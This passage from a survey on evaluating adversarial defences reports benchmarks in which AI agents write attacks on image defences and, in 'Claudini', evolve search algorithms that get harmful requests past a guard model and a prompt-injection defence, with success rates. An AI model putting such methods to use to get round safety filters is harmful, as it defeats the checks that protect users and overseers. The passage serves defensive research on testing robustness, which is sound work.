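Two of the researchers behind that conclusion, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, later helped build a benchmark to measure how well AI agents can break defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) give an agent a paper describing an image defence, together with its code, and ask for a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark has 75 implementations, of which 51 are researchers' own untidy code and 24 are versions rewritten as course exercises. Getting the code to run was a large part of the work, and Carlini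 and colleagues could reproduce the defences in only 46 of 211 suitable papers with public code.

An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations. Models have improved a great deal since Opus 4, so agents can probably break more of the real defences now. Some of the defences already had published attacks that a model might have seen in training, but giving the agents those attack papers did not help them much. The researchers warn that a successful attack on the benchmark doesn't prove that a defence is broken, since they may have run the defence with poor settings.

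*Claudini* (2026) instead uses agents to write new search algorithms, which then produce the attacks. An agent starts with more than 30 published algorithms and their results, proposes a variation, tests it with a fixed amount of computation and repeats. The agents' best algorithm got 80% of 40 harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a guard model from OpenAI, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm. Against a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the agents' best algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best existing one, even though the agents had developed theirs on unrelated models.

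The agents made most of their progress by combining and adjusting methods that people had already published. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one of those methods, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

The 2020 claim has only partly held up. No fixed program breaks every defence, and AutoAttack, for example, recently did poorly against CrossMax. But an agent that reads a defence's code and writes an attack for it is doing the tailoring that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do. The evidence that agents can do this is still weaker for defences with many parts. *Claudini* attacked single models, so its agents never had to work out which component mattered, and fooling a guard model only helps an attacker if the main model then answers the request.

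Automated attacks also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *APEX* describes a trial of AutoDojo, an automated attack that did little better than the benchmark's original attacks. *APEX* leaves the trial out of its main results because the attack put too little extra pressure on the defence. This was right, because including the trial would have made the defence look better tested than it was.

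### Failed attacks and certificates

A failed attack shows that one search, with one budget and one amount of computation, did not find a way past the defence. The strength of this evidence depends on the search. A failure is more convincing if the same attack beats the undefended control, passes the unit test and does no better with extra steps, and if skilled people who know the design have also failed. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues put it, an evaluation can only fail to prove that the defence is broken. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a claim of robustness to a theorem, which nobody should believe merely because no one has found a counterexample.

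A certificate is a proof that, for a particular input, no change within the budget can alter the answer, whichever attack someone uses. Attacks therefore give an upper limit on the number of safe inputs, and certificates give a lower limit. In the photograph-sorting example, the attacks beat 61 of 100 photographs, so at most 39 are safe. If 20 of those 39 had certificates, the true number would be between 20 and 39. The other 19 might be safe even though no one can prove it, or might fall to a better attack.

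Some certificates hold only with high probability. Randomised smoothing, for instance, estimates its guarantee from perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each input, so every answer takes a lot of computation. A certificate also covers only what its proof describes. One that guarantees the vote's label doesn't guarantee that the gate will accept it, so an attacker could still make the gate send every photograph to a person.

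Attackers can also exceed the budget. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to defeat certified defences. It makes changes that are larger than the certified budget but smooth enough to look natural, and the defence then issues a certificate for the wrong label. The proof remains correct because the altered image is far from any image the defence would label differently, but it applies only to that image and not to the original.

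Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified defences were less robust than adversarially trained ones. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues judged that deployed systems handling both images and text still lacked a defence that satisfactorily combined provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale to large models.
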